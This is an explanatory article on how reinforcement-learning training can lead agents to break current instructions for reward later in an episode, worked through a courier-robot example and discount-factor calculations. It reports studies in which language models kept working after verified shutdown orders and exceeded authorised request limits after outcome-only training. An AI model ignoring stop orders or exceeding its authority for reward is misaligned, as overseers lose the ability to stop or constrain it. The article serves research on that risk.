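# When agents disobey the current instruction to serve rewards expected later in the episode

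## What does it mean to disobey now for reward later?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine, called an agent, by trial and feedback. The agent acts in some environment, a program scores the results with numbers, and the training procedure adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Engineers have used the method on game players and robots, and AI companies use it on language models that write software or do office work over many steps. These agents also receive instructions. An instruction often applies to only part of a task, while the training procedure usually adds up the scores for the whole task. If breaking an instruction early raises later scores by more than any points lost by doing so, training makes the agent more likely to break it. This can happen even when the agent understands the instruction and the scores measure the work accurately.

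### One shift of a courier robot

A courier robot stands at a loading dock with parcels on board. Its operator tells it to wait there, and some minutes later will tell it to deliver the parcels. Nothing physically stops the robot from leaving early. If it does, it will be partway to the first address when the delivery order comes, and it will deliver more parcels before the shift ends. The operator may have had a good reason for the wait, perhaps a lorry reversing into the lane, but the scoring doesn't take that into account.

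The robot's *state* at each step consists of its position, its load, the time and the latest instruction. Its *policy* is the rule that selects an action in each state. In modern systems, the policy is usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. A *reward* is a number the robot receives after an action. Suppose it earns a reward for each parcel it delivers and a small one for each minute it stays at the dock during the wait. An *episode* is the stretch of interaction over which training adds up those rewards, here the whole shift. A *phase* is a part of the episode with its own instruction or reward rule, so the shift has a waiting phase and a delivery phase. The *current instruction* is what the operator has told the robot to do, or not to do, at the present step.

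The sum of an episode's rewards is the *return*. Training often gives later rewards less weight, multiplying each one by a *discount factor*, a number γ between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With the discount factor γ at 1, a parcel delivered at the end of the shift counts as much as one delivered at the start. At 0.9, ten extra steps of delay cut a reward to about a third of its value. At 0, only the next reward counts, so getting a head start on later deliveries during a waiting step adds nothing to the return from that step.

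Leaving early benefits the robot because it raises the *continuation value*, the return an agent can expect from a given state onward. When the delivery order arrives, a robot two streets along the route has a higher continuation value than one at the dock. Loussouarn, Nayak and Leung (2026), in *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?*, study this kind of transition between phases, which are consecutive parts of one run, each with its own reward rule. The actions in one phase determine the state in which the next begins. They prove that a controller scored on the full run will accept a smaller reward in the present phase if the next phase then starts from a good enough position. Their agents receive no verbal instructions, so the proof covers only the incentive and not disobedience itself.

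Engineers want reinforcement learning agents to give up reward now for more later. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the example of a drone that serves a dense crowd of users while its battery runs low. Staying earns more reward immediately, but flying off to recharge can earn more over the whole mission, and when it does, a well-trained drone should go. If the drone were instructed to hold position over the crowd, the same flight would be disobedience. The instruction doesn't change how the return is calculated unless the designer has attached a reward to holding position.

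The courier can learn the same behaviour without planning. Early in training its policy is partly random, and in some episodes it drifts away from the dock before the order comes. The return covers the whole shift, not just the waiting phase that the operator's instruction covers, and these episodes tend to end with more parcels delivered and a higher return. Training therefore makes the actions in them more probable, including the early departure. The policy receives the instruction to wait as part of the state, and this training strengthens the habit of following it only if following it raises the return. A language model usually has some habit of obedience from earlier training, but this training still pushes it towards the same behaviour.

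It therefore matters where the episode really ends, and the designers' label can be wrong. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes the "intuitive episode", a natural-looking unit such as one game of chess or one conversation, from the "incentivized episode", the span over which training actively punishes a model for failing to optimise. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent that each day can either take a reward of 1 for itself or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. If training pushes the agent to give away the 10, the incentivized episode is longer than a day, even if the engineers call each day an episode. As Carlsmith understands it, plain policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from the returns of sampled runs, learn to take the 1. Similarly, the courier's engineers might log the wait and the deliveries as two episodes. If the training procedure still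 credits the waiting steps with income from the deliveries, both belong to one incentivized episode, and the courier still has an incentive to leave early.

### Which broken instructions count

A broken instruction can have many causes. A case is an instance of the trade, present obedience given up for later reward, when three things hold:

1. The agent could have obeyed.
2. The instruction was in force at that step, and the agent had access to it.
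3. Breaking it raised the reward that the agent could expect later in the episode.

"Expect" means on average, given the situation at that step, so a lucky or unlucky outcome does not change whether a breach qualifies. Training favours the breach only if the later gain exceeds any reward lost immediately.

The closest formal match comes from Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, who built tasks for language models in which breaking a stated rule pays. Shen puts the rules in the task instructions and runs a reference solution, through the same tools the model will have, to confirm that a rule-keeping run can complete the job. Shen then establishes the highest reward that rule-keeping can earn, or an upper limit on it, and runs a rule-breaking solution that beats it. In symbols, with V for reward and C for the set of runs that keep the rules, the requirement is

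max V(run in C) < max V(run outside C).

The same tasks show why counting broken rules is too crude a measure. In one of them, the model had to complete computing jobs without exceeding an authorised number of external requests. Before any of Shen's training, it broke the rules in 27.1% of 48 attempts, but it broke them and earned more reward than any rule-keeping run could have in only 12.5% of the 48. Shen's test is strict, though, and probably misses some of the pressure to break rules. Training compares a model's attempts with one another, so it can reinforce a breach that beats the model's usual obedient attempts, even if a perfect obedient run would have beaten that breach.

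Whether an instruction is in force can depend on a permission that the finished work doesn't show. Shen pairs tasks that have the same work and reward but different authorisation, so the same sequence of actions is a violation in one and legitimate in the other. Leaving the dock, for example, is disobedience only if the operator hasn't yet released the courier.

An agent may also break a rule because it is unable to follow it, which is a separate problem from disobeying for reward. According to *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following* (2026), models often perform worse as the number of constraints in a task rises, so a courier with twenty rules may break one without gaining anything. Shen's reference run proves that the task can be done obediently, but not that a particular model can do it. The model's own record is better evidence of its ability, since before training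 it completed the job within the rules in 72.9% of attempts.

An agent that has lost the habit of following instructions can look much like one that disobeys for later reward. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers models for software work, reinforcement learning tends to erode a model's habit of following the rules in its opening instructions when training doesn't supervise that habit. When this happened, over half of the tasks earned zero reward because the model broke a rule before its code was scored. Those violations lowered the total reward, so later reward cannot explain them.

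An agent may also disobey because it misreads an instruction. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ordered language models to stop in the middle of a task, and the model Kimi K3 took one order, which cited a nearly exhausted budget, as a reason to finish quickly. Refusing on ethical grounds is also different from disobeying for later reward. A courier that refuses to leave a parcel across a fire exit, because someone could get hurt, would refuse even if that meant fewer deliveries for the rest of the shift.

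The clearest way to tell whether later reward, rather than one of these other causes, explains the disobedience is to change that reward and keep the instruction the same. For example, researchers could train one courier in shifts where leaving early allows more deliveries, and another in shifts where every delivery slot is fixed and leaving early gains nothing. If only the first learns to leave early, the later reward is the likely cause. If both do, another cause is involved. The rewards have to differ during training, because an agent that has already learned to leave early may keep doing so for some time after the reward for it disappears. Few experiments make this comparison.

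### Three forms of the trade

The trade recurs in three forms, and the evidence for them is uneven.

In the courier's case, a new instruction replaces the old one in the next phase. Lin, Marchesini and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Instruction Compliance in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of simulated robots whose instructions arrived and changed mid-episode. They argue that when the reward simply follows whichever instruction is in force, agents may ignore an instruction that gets in the way of the main task, or change their ordinary behaviour in anticipation of later instructions. Both problems arise because the value of a state under one instruction includes the value of the states that may follow under another. In a box-pushing task, teams with this reward followed only 5% of their instructions.

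That figure is weaker evidence for the trade than it looks, because teams trained with a comparison method complied just 6% of the time. Lin and colleagues had those teams keep a single instruction for each whole episode, so no later instruction could contribute any reward. Obeying in this task could mean abandoning a reward of 300 for pushing the large box. Much of the failure may come from teams not learning to respond to the instruction at all, so the result resembles the trade but doesn't isolate it.

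A *standing constraint* is a rule stated once that applies for the rest of the episode. Suppose the operator tells the courier robot at the start of the shift never to use the station footbridge, which is the shortest way to half the addresses. No later instruction lifts the rule, and it directly hinders the final result. The courier disobeys if it crosses the footbridge at any point in the run, even if it comes back. Shen checks the record of each run because the finished work alone might not show the breach.

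Shen's tasks provide the most direct evidence for any of the three forms. In the task with the limited allowance, extra requests produce more genuine output, so the reward accurately measures work and the model still earns more by exceeding its authority. Shen rewarded only the result at the end of the episode (outcome-only training), so breaking the rule brings no immediate penalty and affects reward only later. After this training, the share of attempts with a profitable violation rose from 12.5% to 70.8%. Shen controlled the incentive and compared the same model before and after training, as is necessary to support a causal claim. The main limits are that the experiments used one small model, of about 4 billion parameters, and that Shen designed the tasks so that violations would increase reward.

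An order to stop is the simplest case of this incentive. Suppose the courier has two parcels left when the operator tells it to shut down. It can earn the reward for both parcels by carrying on, but it earns nothing more if it obeys, unless the designer has attached a reward to stopping. In theory this should readily produce disobedience, but the evidence that later reward is the cause is weaker for stop orders than for standing constraints.

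Biyani and colleagues inserted shutdown requests into recorded runs and tested seven language models 63,000 times, giving each model a tool to check whether the request came from its authorised operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8% and 3.6% of cases on two sets of benchmark tasks, and in 1.4% of cases in recorded sessions with software developers. In the developer sessions, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt about its authority doesn't explain those responses well. In about a quarter of all non-compliant responses from the developer sessions, the model's stated reason was that the task came first.

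That reason fits a model that disobeys now for reward later, but it fits equally well with a model that has learned from examples of human work to finish what it starts. Biyani and colleagues tested already trained models and did not vary the rewards used in training, so their figures show how often models carry on after an order to stop, but not whether rewards for finishing caused this.

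## When does disobeying earn more over the whole episode?

Disobeying the current instruction earns more over the whole episode when the reward the agent gains later, discounted for the delay, exceeds the reward it gives up now.

### The threshold

Take an agent at the start of a phase that lasts T steps, with another phase to follow. It can obey the current instruction or break it. Let F be the reward it expects to collect before the phase ends, and V its continuation value when the next phase begins. Both depend on the choice. The next phase is T steps away, so discounting multiplies V by γ^T, and the two returns are

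return from obeying = F(obey) + γ^T · V(obey)

return from breaking = F(break) + γ^T · V(break)

Breaking the instruction earns more when the lower line exceeds the upper one. Collecting the later rewards on the left and the present ones on the right gives

γ^T · [V(break) − V(obey)] > F(obey) − F(break).

The left side is the discounted gain in continuation value, and the right side is the reward given up now.

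Loussouarn and colleagues prove this inequality for an agent that must choose between two goals in the first of two phases. Leaving out one superscript, they write it as

γ^T₀ · [V₁(μ₀₁) − V₁(μ₀₀)] > F₀₀(s) − F₀₁(s).

Here s is the state in which the agent chooses, and T₀ is the length of the first phase. Goal 00 earns more reward during that phase, while goal 01 leaves the agent in a better position for the next. F₀₀(s) and F₀₁(s) are the expected discounted rewards in the first phase under each goal. Because chance affects where the agent ends up, μ₀₀ and μ₀₁ are probability distributions over the states in which the second phase may begin. V₁ is the continuation value averaged over one of these distributions. To apply the result to disobedience, we can treat goal 00 as obeying the instruction and goal 01 as breaking it.

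The proof relies on the return splitting into a separate part for each phase, so the first phase can affect the second only through the state it leaves behind. That state has to include anything that changes later rewards. If an operator docks a courier's pay for an early departure, the record of the departure is part of the state and lowers V(break).

The difference between the two sides measures how much the agent loses by obeying. If an instruction carries no reward of its own, the right side is zero, and any gain in continuation value, however small or distant, makes disobeying the better choice for every γ above 0. Discounting can restore obedience only if obeying earns an immediate reward.

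### Delay and the discount factor

Suppose the courier robot earns 1 for staying at the dock during the present step. If it uses the step to prepare for its deliveries by setting off, it earns nothing now but adds 3 to its delivery income ten steps later. Breaking the instruction pays when

3γ¹⁰ > 1,

so the break-even discount factor is (1/3)^(1/10), or about 0.896. With γ at 0.99, the delayed gain is worth 2.71 and the courier does better by leaving. At 0.85 the gain is worth only 0.59, and the courier does better by staying.

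A longer delay raises the break-even γ. If the extra income arrives after 100 steps instead of ten, leaving earns more only if γ exceeds about 0.989. At the common setting of 0.99, which Loussouarn and colleagues used in training, leaving is still slightly better, because the discounted gain is 1.10 and the reward given up is 1. With a delay of more than 109 steps, staying earns more at that setting. In general, if the agent gives up a reward c now for a gain g after k steps, the break-even γ is (c/g)^(1/k). With a gain of 30 instead of 3, the courier's break-even γ for a ten-step delay falls from 0.896 to 0.712.

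How far ahead an agent's incentives reach depends on what counts as a step as well as on γ, because the delay k is measured in steps. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setup for language models, in which each step produces one token, a word or fragment of a word. With γ = 0.99 per token, a reward 1,000 tokens away shrinks to about 0.004% of its value. If a step is instead a whole turn, in which the model acts and sees the result, the same γ leaves about 90% of the value of a reward ten turns away.

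The better choice can also change while an instruction is in force. Suppose the courier uses γ = 0.85 and would gain 3 when deliveries begin no matter when in the wait it prepares. The gain is worth 0.96 with seven steps to go, so the courier stays, but 1.13 with six to go, so it leaves. An operator who watched only the start of the wait would see the courier obey. In practice, leaving later usually gives a smaller head start, which counteracts this effect.

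The reward given up by leaving can also add up. If the courier forfeits 1 at each of ten waiting steps, it gives up 1 + γ + … + γ⁹, which is 9.56 at γ = 0.99, far more than the 2.71 it gains by leaving. If the designer sets the reward at 0.1 per step instead, the courier gives up only 0.96, and leaving again earns more.

### The order of the phases and the end of the episode

If the courier instead delivers first and waits afterwards, leaving the dock during the final wait still reduces the reward by 1 but gains nothing, because no deliveries follow. The courier should therefore stay at the dock for every value of γ.

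The agent could still disobey during the delivery phase by turning back early to be at the dock when the wait begins. With the same rewards as before, it would give up a parcel worth 3 for a waiting reward of 1 ten steps later, which lowers its total reward even without discounting. Reversing the phases has therefore removed the incentive to disobey in both.

This depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order. If turning back early secured five waiting rewards of 1 each, starting ten steps later, they would be worth a total of 4.43 at γ = 0.99, and the courier would do better to abandon the parcel. At γ = 0.95 they would be worth 2.71, and it should finish the delivery. Disobeying earns more when an instruction that carries little reward comes before a phase that offers much more, provided that the agent can use the earlier phase to prepare.

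In the last phase both continuation values at the end are zero, and the inequality becomes

0 > F(obey) − F(break).

In the final phase of an episode, disobeying can earn more only through rewards later in that phase. This is still possible if the phase has many steps. For example, a courier that crosses a forbidden footbridge during its final round of deliveries collects the benefit a few minutes later, in the same phase. On the last step, no later reward remains.

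An order to stop is the last phase of an episode only if the agent obeys it. Suppose the courier has two parcels left, worth 3 each, and could deliver them after ten and twenty steps. Carrying on is then worth 5.17 at γ = 0.99, so obeying earns more only if the reward for stopping exceeds 5.17.

The training method can also extend the return past the point where a run stops. Some methods *bootstrap*, meaning they use an estimate of the continuation value in place of rewards the run has not reached. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends bootstrapping when a run stops only because of a time limit and the task would otherwise continue. In its example, an agent trained this way learns to head for the goal that is most rewarding over an indefinite period. If the estimate for the courier includes later deliveries, its wait is not a last phase, even when the engineers log the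 wait as a separate episode.

### When the next phase is uncertain

If the delivery order comes with probability p, and the shift otherwise ends, the expected gain from preparing is p times as large. At γ = 0.99 the courier's gain of 2.71 becomes 2.71p, so leaving earns more than staying only if the order comes in more than about 37% of shifts.

The risk may instead be spread over every step. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) describes the standard result that if an episode has a fixed chance of 1 − γ of ending at each step, its expected total reward without discounting equals the total discounted by γ. A discount factor of 0.99 has the same effect as a 1% chance per step that the shift ends. When both discounting and this risk apply, their factors multiply. If the courier already discounts at 0.99 and its shift also has a 5% chance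 of ending at each step, the gain falls to 1.62, and leaving still earns more. With a 10% chance, the gain falls to 0.95, and staying earns more.

Real interruptions may cluster at particular moments. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) extends the equivalence to any distribution of episode lengths by weighting each reward by the probability that the episode is still running when the reward arrives. If an operator sends half the robots home when the wait ends, and none at other times, the weight stays at 1 throughout the wait and then drops to 0.5, a pattern that no single value of γ can reproduce.

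The equivalence breaks down if the agent's actions affect the chance of ending, as *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria* also notes. Suppose, with no discounting, that the coming deliveries are worth 5 to a courier that waited and 8 to one that left early. A 50% chance that any shift ends before the deliveries halves both figures. This cuts the gain from leaving early from 3 to 1.5, which is still more than the reward of 1 for waiting. If the operator instead ends only the shifts of couriers that left early, again half the time, leaving early is worth 4 and waiting is worth 6, including the reward for waiting, so the same 50% risk now deters the courier from leaving early.

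An agent can adapt to the next phase only if it has some information about what that phase will be. Loussouarn and colleagues find that when phases repeat in a fixed cycle, it is enough to observe the current phase and how many steps of it have passed. If the same phase occurs twice in a cycle with different successors, the agent must also know which occurrence it is in. For instance, a courier might wait once before deliveries and once before recharging. If it observes only that it is waiting, it has to treat both waits alike.

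When the courier can't tell which task follows a wait, the best policy depends on the average gain from leaving. Suppose leaving gains 3 before deliveries and nothing before recharging, with γ = 0.99. If half the waits precede deliveries, the average discounted gain is 1.36, and the best policy is to leave during every wait, even before recharging. If only 30% do, the average is 0.81, and the best policy is to stay every time. A courier that could tell the waits apart would leave only before deliveries. Hiding the schedule can therefore reduce or increase disobedience, depending on how often waits precede deliveries.

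The courier can make the distinction without an explicit forecast. If it carries parcels only before a delivery phase, the parcels on board are enough for training to link leaving with later reward. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* gives an example of an agent that does not observe the remaining time and heads for the nearest goal even when it cannot arrive before the run ends. A courier without a clock might likewise leave during the final wait because leaving during earlier waits led to reward. Changes to the agent's reward function raise a separate problem, since the agent could value the next phase by either its old rewards or its new ones.

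### A single reward at the end

So far the courier has earned something at the time for obeying. Outcome-only training removes that payment. Yang and colleagues report that language-model training commonly sets γ to 1 and, in many setups, gives a single reward when the episode ends. If that reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the expected return is simply the probability of success. Breaking a rule then pays whenever

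P(success after breaking) > P(success after obeying).

An improvement from 80% to 81% is enough for disobeying to earn more. The loss from the violation, on the right side of the earlier inequality, is now zero unless the final test checks for the violation.

Lowering γ made the courier obey because it shrank the delayed gain but not the immediate reward for obeying. When the only reward comes at the end of the episode, obeying earns no immediate reward. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that if every episode lasts exactly H steps, the discounted return is γ^H times the probability of success. Discounting therefore shrinks every policy's return by the same proportion and leaves their ranking unchanged, so a rule-breaking policy that was best at γ = 1 is still best at γ = 0.9.

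Many tasks end as soon as the agent succeeds, however. In that case, as Adalat and colleagues show, success after T steps earns γ^T, and discounting favours faster routes. If the route that keeps the rules takes 40 steps and the one that breaks them takes 20, discounting favours the violation even when both routes always succeed:

| γ | Keeping the rules, 40 steps | Breaking them, 20 steps | Ratio | Difference |
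|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.99 | 0.669 | 0.818 | 1.22 | 0.149 |
| 0.95 | 0.129 | 0.358 | 2.79 | 0.230 |
| 0.90 | 0.015 | 0.122 | 8.23 | 0.107 |

Without discounting, the two routes earn the same reward. At γ = 0.99, the violating route earns 22% more, and the ratio between their rewards keeps growing as γ falls. But the absolute difference peaks at 0.25 when γ is about 0.966, then shrinks because both rewards approach zero. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to how large a fixed penalty must be to cancel the advantage.

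Discounting favours faster routes, so it would favour obedience in a task where breaking the rules took longer. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, and the permitted route succeeds 70% of the time in 20 steps, while a forbidden one succeeds 80% of the time in 40. Without discounting, the forbidden route has the higher expected return, 0.80 against 0.70. At γ = 0.99 it has the lower one, 0.54 against 0.57.

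Discounting can also create an incentive to disobey where there was none. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) analyses tasks with a single success-or-failure reward at the end. It proves that when γ is close enough to 1, the best policy has the highest available chance of success and, among policies that tie on that, the shortest successful runs. A lower γ can favour a shorter policy that succeeds less often. If success earns a reward of 1, and a permitted route always succeeds in 40 steps while a forbidden shortcut succeeds 75% of the time in 20, the permitted route has the higher expected discounted reward at γ = 0.99 (0.67 against 0.61), but the shortcut does at γ = 0.98 (0.50 against 0.45). The shortcut becomes the better choice when γ falls below about 0.986.

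Adalat and colleagues bound the distortion that discounting introduces when episodes can end early. Keeping that distortion small can require a γ very close to 1. With a limit of 40 steps, a γ of about 0.99975 guarantees that the discounted return stays within 0.01 of the probability of success. By that measure, a γ of 0.99 gives the agent a substantial preference for speed.

Experiments with language models confirm that discounting shortens their runs. Ayoub and colleagues discounted the reward for correct answers to mathematics problems by the number of reasoning tokens, and their models gave substantially shorter responses at the same accuracy. In *GEM* (2025), a small language model had to guess a number between 1 and 50, learning after each guess whether the target was higher or lower. With smaller values of γ it needed fewer turns, approaching the roughly 5.6 needed when repeatedly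 halving the range. The short route was legitimate in both experiments, so neither tested whether a model would break a rule to finish sooner.

Developers who want agents to finish long jobs also have a practical reason not to discount later rewards. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on everyday tasks in apps, such as moving a wake-up alarm and turning off the others, and rewarded each turn for the progress it made. Discounting the returns from each turn shortened the runs, but the models failed more of the hard tasks, and undiscounted returns worked better for all three model sizes. With the largest model, a competing method with γ = 0.95 completed 57% of one set of test tasks, against 75% for a standard method that used only the final outcome. Ma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the discount. Without discounting (γ = 1), any rise in the chance of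 success can make up for the reward lost by disobeying an instruction.

### Discount rules that overturn a plan to obey

With a constant discount factor γ, an agent's ranking of two future options doesn't change merely because time passes. Moving ten steps closer to both divides each value by γ¹⁰, so the larger one stays larger. With some other ways of weighting future rewards, the ranking can change over time, so an agent can plan to obey and then disobey without learning anything new.

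Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, call a discount rule *time-consistent* if the agent never departs from its earlier plan for this reason. They let the weight on a reward depend on both the time of the reward, t, and the time at which the agent evaluates it, k. The rule is time-consistent in every environment exactly when

weight at time k = αₖ × weight at time 1

for every reward still to come, where αₖ is a single scaling number for that moment. The agent may value the whole future more or less as it ages, but it must not change the relative weights of two future rewards.

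A *constant-horizon* rule fails this test. It counts every reward fewer than H steps away in full and ignores the rest, so it starts counting new rewards as time passes. Suppose the courier has a horizon of 15 steps and the order to wait takes effect at step 10. Staying earns 1 at step 10, and leaving earns 3 at step 20. At step 0 the courier counts rewards only up to step 14, so it plans to obey. At step 6 it also counts the reward at step 20, so it changes its plan and leaves at step 10.

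Lattimore and Hutter give a more extreme case with a horizon of two steps. Their agent can collect a reward or move on, and the reward on offer rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. At each step the agent waits for the slightly larger reward that is now within its horizon, so it never collects anything. An agent with an ordinary discount factor below 1 would eventually stop and take the reward.

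*Hyperbolic discounting*, which economists often use to model human impatience, divides a reward by 1 plus a multiple of the delay. Each extra step of delay therefore matters less than the one before. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, calculate that when the multiple is 1, the first step halves a reward's weight, while the tenth leaves 10/11 of what remained. Under this rule, the courier plans to disobey but later abandons the plan. At step 0, staying is worth 1/11, or 0.09, and leaving is worth 3/21, or 0.14, so the courier plans to leave. At step 10, staying is worth 1 and leaving is worth 3/11, or 0.27, so it stays.

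For hyperbolic discounting to overturn a plan to obey, the reward for disobeying has to arrive before the reward for obeying. Suppose completing the wait pays 3 at step 14, while leaving at step 10 produces a quick delivery worth 2 at step 11:

| Viewed from | Completing the wait | Leaving early | Preferred choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 3/15 = 0.20 | 2/12 = 0.17 | Obey |
| Step 10 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 2/2 = 1.00 | Disobey |

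With γ = 0.9 instead, the courier would prefer to complete the wait from both points of view.

The hyperbolic shape causes this reversal only if the agent restarts the curve at every step. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives such a curve from uncertainty about how likely an episode is to end at each step. An episode that has already lasted a long time probably has a low risk of ending, so an agent that takes this into account gives distant rewards more weight as the episode continues. In the courier's original choice between 1 at step 10 and 3 at step 20, such an agent at step 10 would give the later reward a weight of 11/21, making it worth 1.57, more than the 1 available immediately. It would therefore leave, as it had planned at step 0. Its new weights are the old ones rescaled, so it meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition. Moghimi and colleagues avoid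 reversals similarly, by fixing the weights at the start of the episode and training a policy that depends on the time elapsed.

Constant horizons occur in practice, for example in game programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter remark that serious reversals seem rare there, probably because few games have rewards arranged in the way reversals require. They also consider an agent that foresees its own reversals, which may find it worthwhile to give up some reward to commit itself to its current plan. At step 0, the courier with the 15-step horizon assigns a value of 1 to staying and 0 to leaving. If it knew that it would later change its mind, it would give up any amount of reward below 1 to lock its wheels until the wait was over.

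## Do small reinforcement-learning agents learn to make this trade?

Small agents do learn to give up reward in the present phase for more in the next, as long as they are trained on the combined reward from both phases. It is less clear whether they break commands for the same reason, because few experiments with small agents include commands, and the results of the main one that does have more than one explanation.

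### How training credits an early breach

The courier robot can learn to leave early without planning, because it sometimes leaves by chance and earns more when it does. In the earlier example, staying at the dock was worth 1 and leaving was worth 2.71. Suppose the courier at first leaves 5% of the time. Its average return is then 0.05 × 2.71 + 0.95 × 1, or about 1.09. Policy-gradient methods compare the return after each action with an average like this one, and researchers call the difference the *advantage*. The advantage is 1.62 for leaving and −0.09 for staying, so training makes leaving more likely. As the courier leaves more often, the average rises further above the return from staying.

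The speed of this process depends on how often the courier leaves in the first place. Suppose a single adjustable number θ sets the probability p of leaving, through p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The average push that training gives to θ is then proportional to

p(1 − p) × (2.71 − 1).

This comes to 0.43 at p = 0.5, 0.081 at p = 0.05, and 0.0017 at p = 0.001. It is zero at p = 0, however large the later reward. Training reinforces a rare breach slowly at first and cannot reinforce one the agent never tries.

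The agent also has to credit the later reward to the courier's decision to leave the dock. The simplest method is to wait until the episode ends and add up all the rewards that followed that decision. *Q-learning* passes the credit back one step at a time. It keeps an estimate of the return for each action in each state. After every step, it moves that estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. The first early delivery raises only the estimate for the step just before it. On later visits, the increase spreads to the step before that, and eventually to the decision to leave.

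Most of the game agents below use *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a policy-gradient method that usually combines the two approaches. At common settings, a reward ten steps away directly contributes 54% of its value to the advantage of the earlier action, while one 100 steps away contributes only 0.2%. Most of the credit for distant rewards therefore has to come through a *critic*, a second network that learns to estimate continuation value. PPO can learn a trade across a long phase only after its critic has learned that some positions at the end of the phase are worth more than others.

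Agents can learn this trade only if rewards from the later phase affect how they are trained to act in the earlier one. Suppose the engineers split each shift in two and train one policy only on the wait and another only on the deliveries. The waiting policy gets no credit for where the agent is when deliveries begin, so leaving the dock lowers its reward by 1 with no gain in return.

### One policy for the whole run, or one for each phase

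Loussouarn and colleagues compared these two arrangements, training all their agents with PPO. In the first, a single shared policy handles every phase. It observes the current phase and how much of it has passed, and it trains on complete runs, so it starts each phase where it ended the last. In the second, each phase has its own specialist, which trains on that phase alone from a fresh starting position. They also tried a *multihead* policy, which trains on complete runs and shares most of its network across phases but has separate output layers. They tested all three on complete runs, with each specialist taking over from wherever the previous one left the agent. A shared policy can in principle reproduce any set of specialists exactly, so differences in behaviour come from training, not from what the policies can represent.

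Their most direct test uses a nine-by-nine grid and two phases of 100 steps. The first phase offers two goals. The primary goal gives a reward of 1, but when the second phase begins, a wall separates the agent from that phase's goal. The safe goal gives a smaller reward but leaves the agent on the same side of the wall as the second phase's goal. Once the agent reaches either goal, it stays there until the phase ends. When the safe goal's reward was 0.9, the shared policy chose it in 96% of episodes and the multihead policy in 98%, while the specialists chose it in only 10%. These are averages over five training runs of 3 million steps each.

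Loussouarn and colleagues also set the safe goal's reward at 0.3 and 0.6, and the policies trained on complete runs chose it more often as its reward rose, as the threshold from the previous section predicts. Without discounting, the safe goal gives the higher total at all three settings. With γ at 0.99, a second-phase reward of 1 is worth only about 0.37 at the start of a 100-step phase. That is more than the 0.1 the agent gives up when the safe goal's reward is 0.9, but less than the 0.7 it gives up when the reward is 0.3. At 0.6 the agent gives up 0.4, which is almost equal to the discounted reward. This rough calculation ignores travel time and the small penalty for each step, but it suggests that these agents respond to the size of the trade and do not simply prefer safe positions.

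Loussouarn and colleagues study which design performs best, and in those terms the shared policy coordinates well and the specialists are short-sighted. Their agents received no instructions, so the safe choice again counts as disobedience only if we treat the first phase's reward as an instruction, much as Lin and colleagues model an instruction as a reward function. On that reading, the shared policy disobeys in 96% of episodes and the specialists obey in 90%. But these agents learned from scratch, with no habit of following instructions, so the experiment cannot show whether the same incentive would overcome such a habit.

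A further experiment tested how much the inherited position matters. Loussouarn and colleagues took trained agents and, without retraining them, changed only what happened at the phase boundary. Either the agent kept its position, or they moved it to a random square from which it could reach the new goal. They did this in three layouts. In the closed trap, a solid wall divides the grid in the second phase. In the bottleneck, the wall has one distant gap. In the aligned layout, the goal is the same in both phases. The table gives the specialists' average reward per step minus the shared policy's:

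| Layout | Agent keeps its position | Agent is moved |
|---|---|---|
| Closed trap | −0.0798 | +0.0060 |
| Bottleneck | +0.0681 | +0.0728 |
| Aligned | −0.0413 | +0.0036 |

In the closed trap, moving the agent eliminated the specialists' entire deficit. They could play the second phase well enough but started it in the wrong place. In the bottleneck, they could get back through the gap, so a poor starting position did them little harm, and they beat the shared policy with or without the move. An agent can gain the most by sacrificing early reward when a bad position is hard to escape.

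The aligned layout complicates this explanation. The goal is the same in both phases, so the agent has nothing to trade, but the specialists still fell behind, and moving the agent removed that deficit too. Part of the penalty in the closed trap may therefore have another cause. For example, the specialists may have started the second phase from positions they had rarely seen in training. The two-goal test is better evidence of the trade because it records the agent's choice in the first phase as well as its total reward.

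Phase length also affects which policy earns more. In a simulation of two airborne platforms that provide wireless coverage to a region 300 km across, the busiest areas moved from phase to phase, and a platform could need up to 100 steps to reach them. With 20 different phases of 100 steps each, the shared policy earned 31.75 per step and the specialists 20.88. With phases of 500 steps, the specialists earned 42.36, the multihead policy 34.15, and the shared policy less than either. The time lost to a poor starting position is only a small part of a long phase. The rewards alone can't establish whether the shared policy moved its platforms before a phase ended, so they are weaker evidence of preparation than the choice between two goals.

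Loussouarn and colleagues also tried to fix the specialists by training them from positions where other specialists had actually stopped. With 500-step phases, this cut their reward from 46.35 to 36.69. The specialists still got no credit for where they finished, and Loussouarn and colleagues think the change also disrupted learning within each phase.

Training language models on the reward for a whole run can also raise that reward at the expense of individual steps. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a coding task in which the whole-run reward rose by 0.331 during training while a separate score for the quality of each step fell by 0.097. A lower step score doesn't necessarily mean that the agent disobeyed an instruction.

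### Preparing for the next goal while obeying the present one

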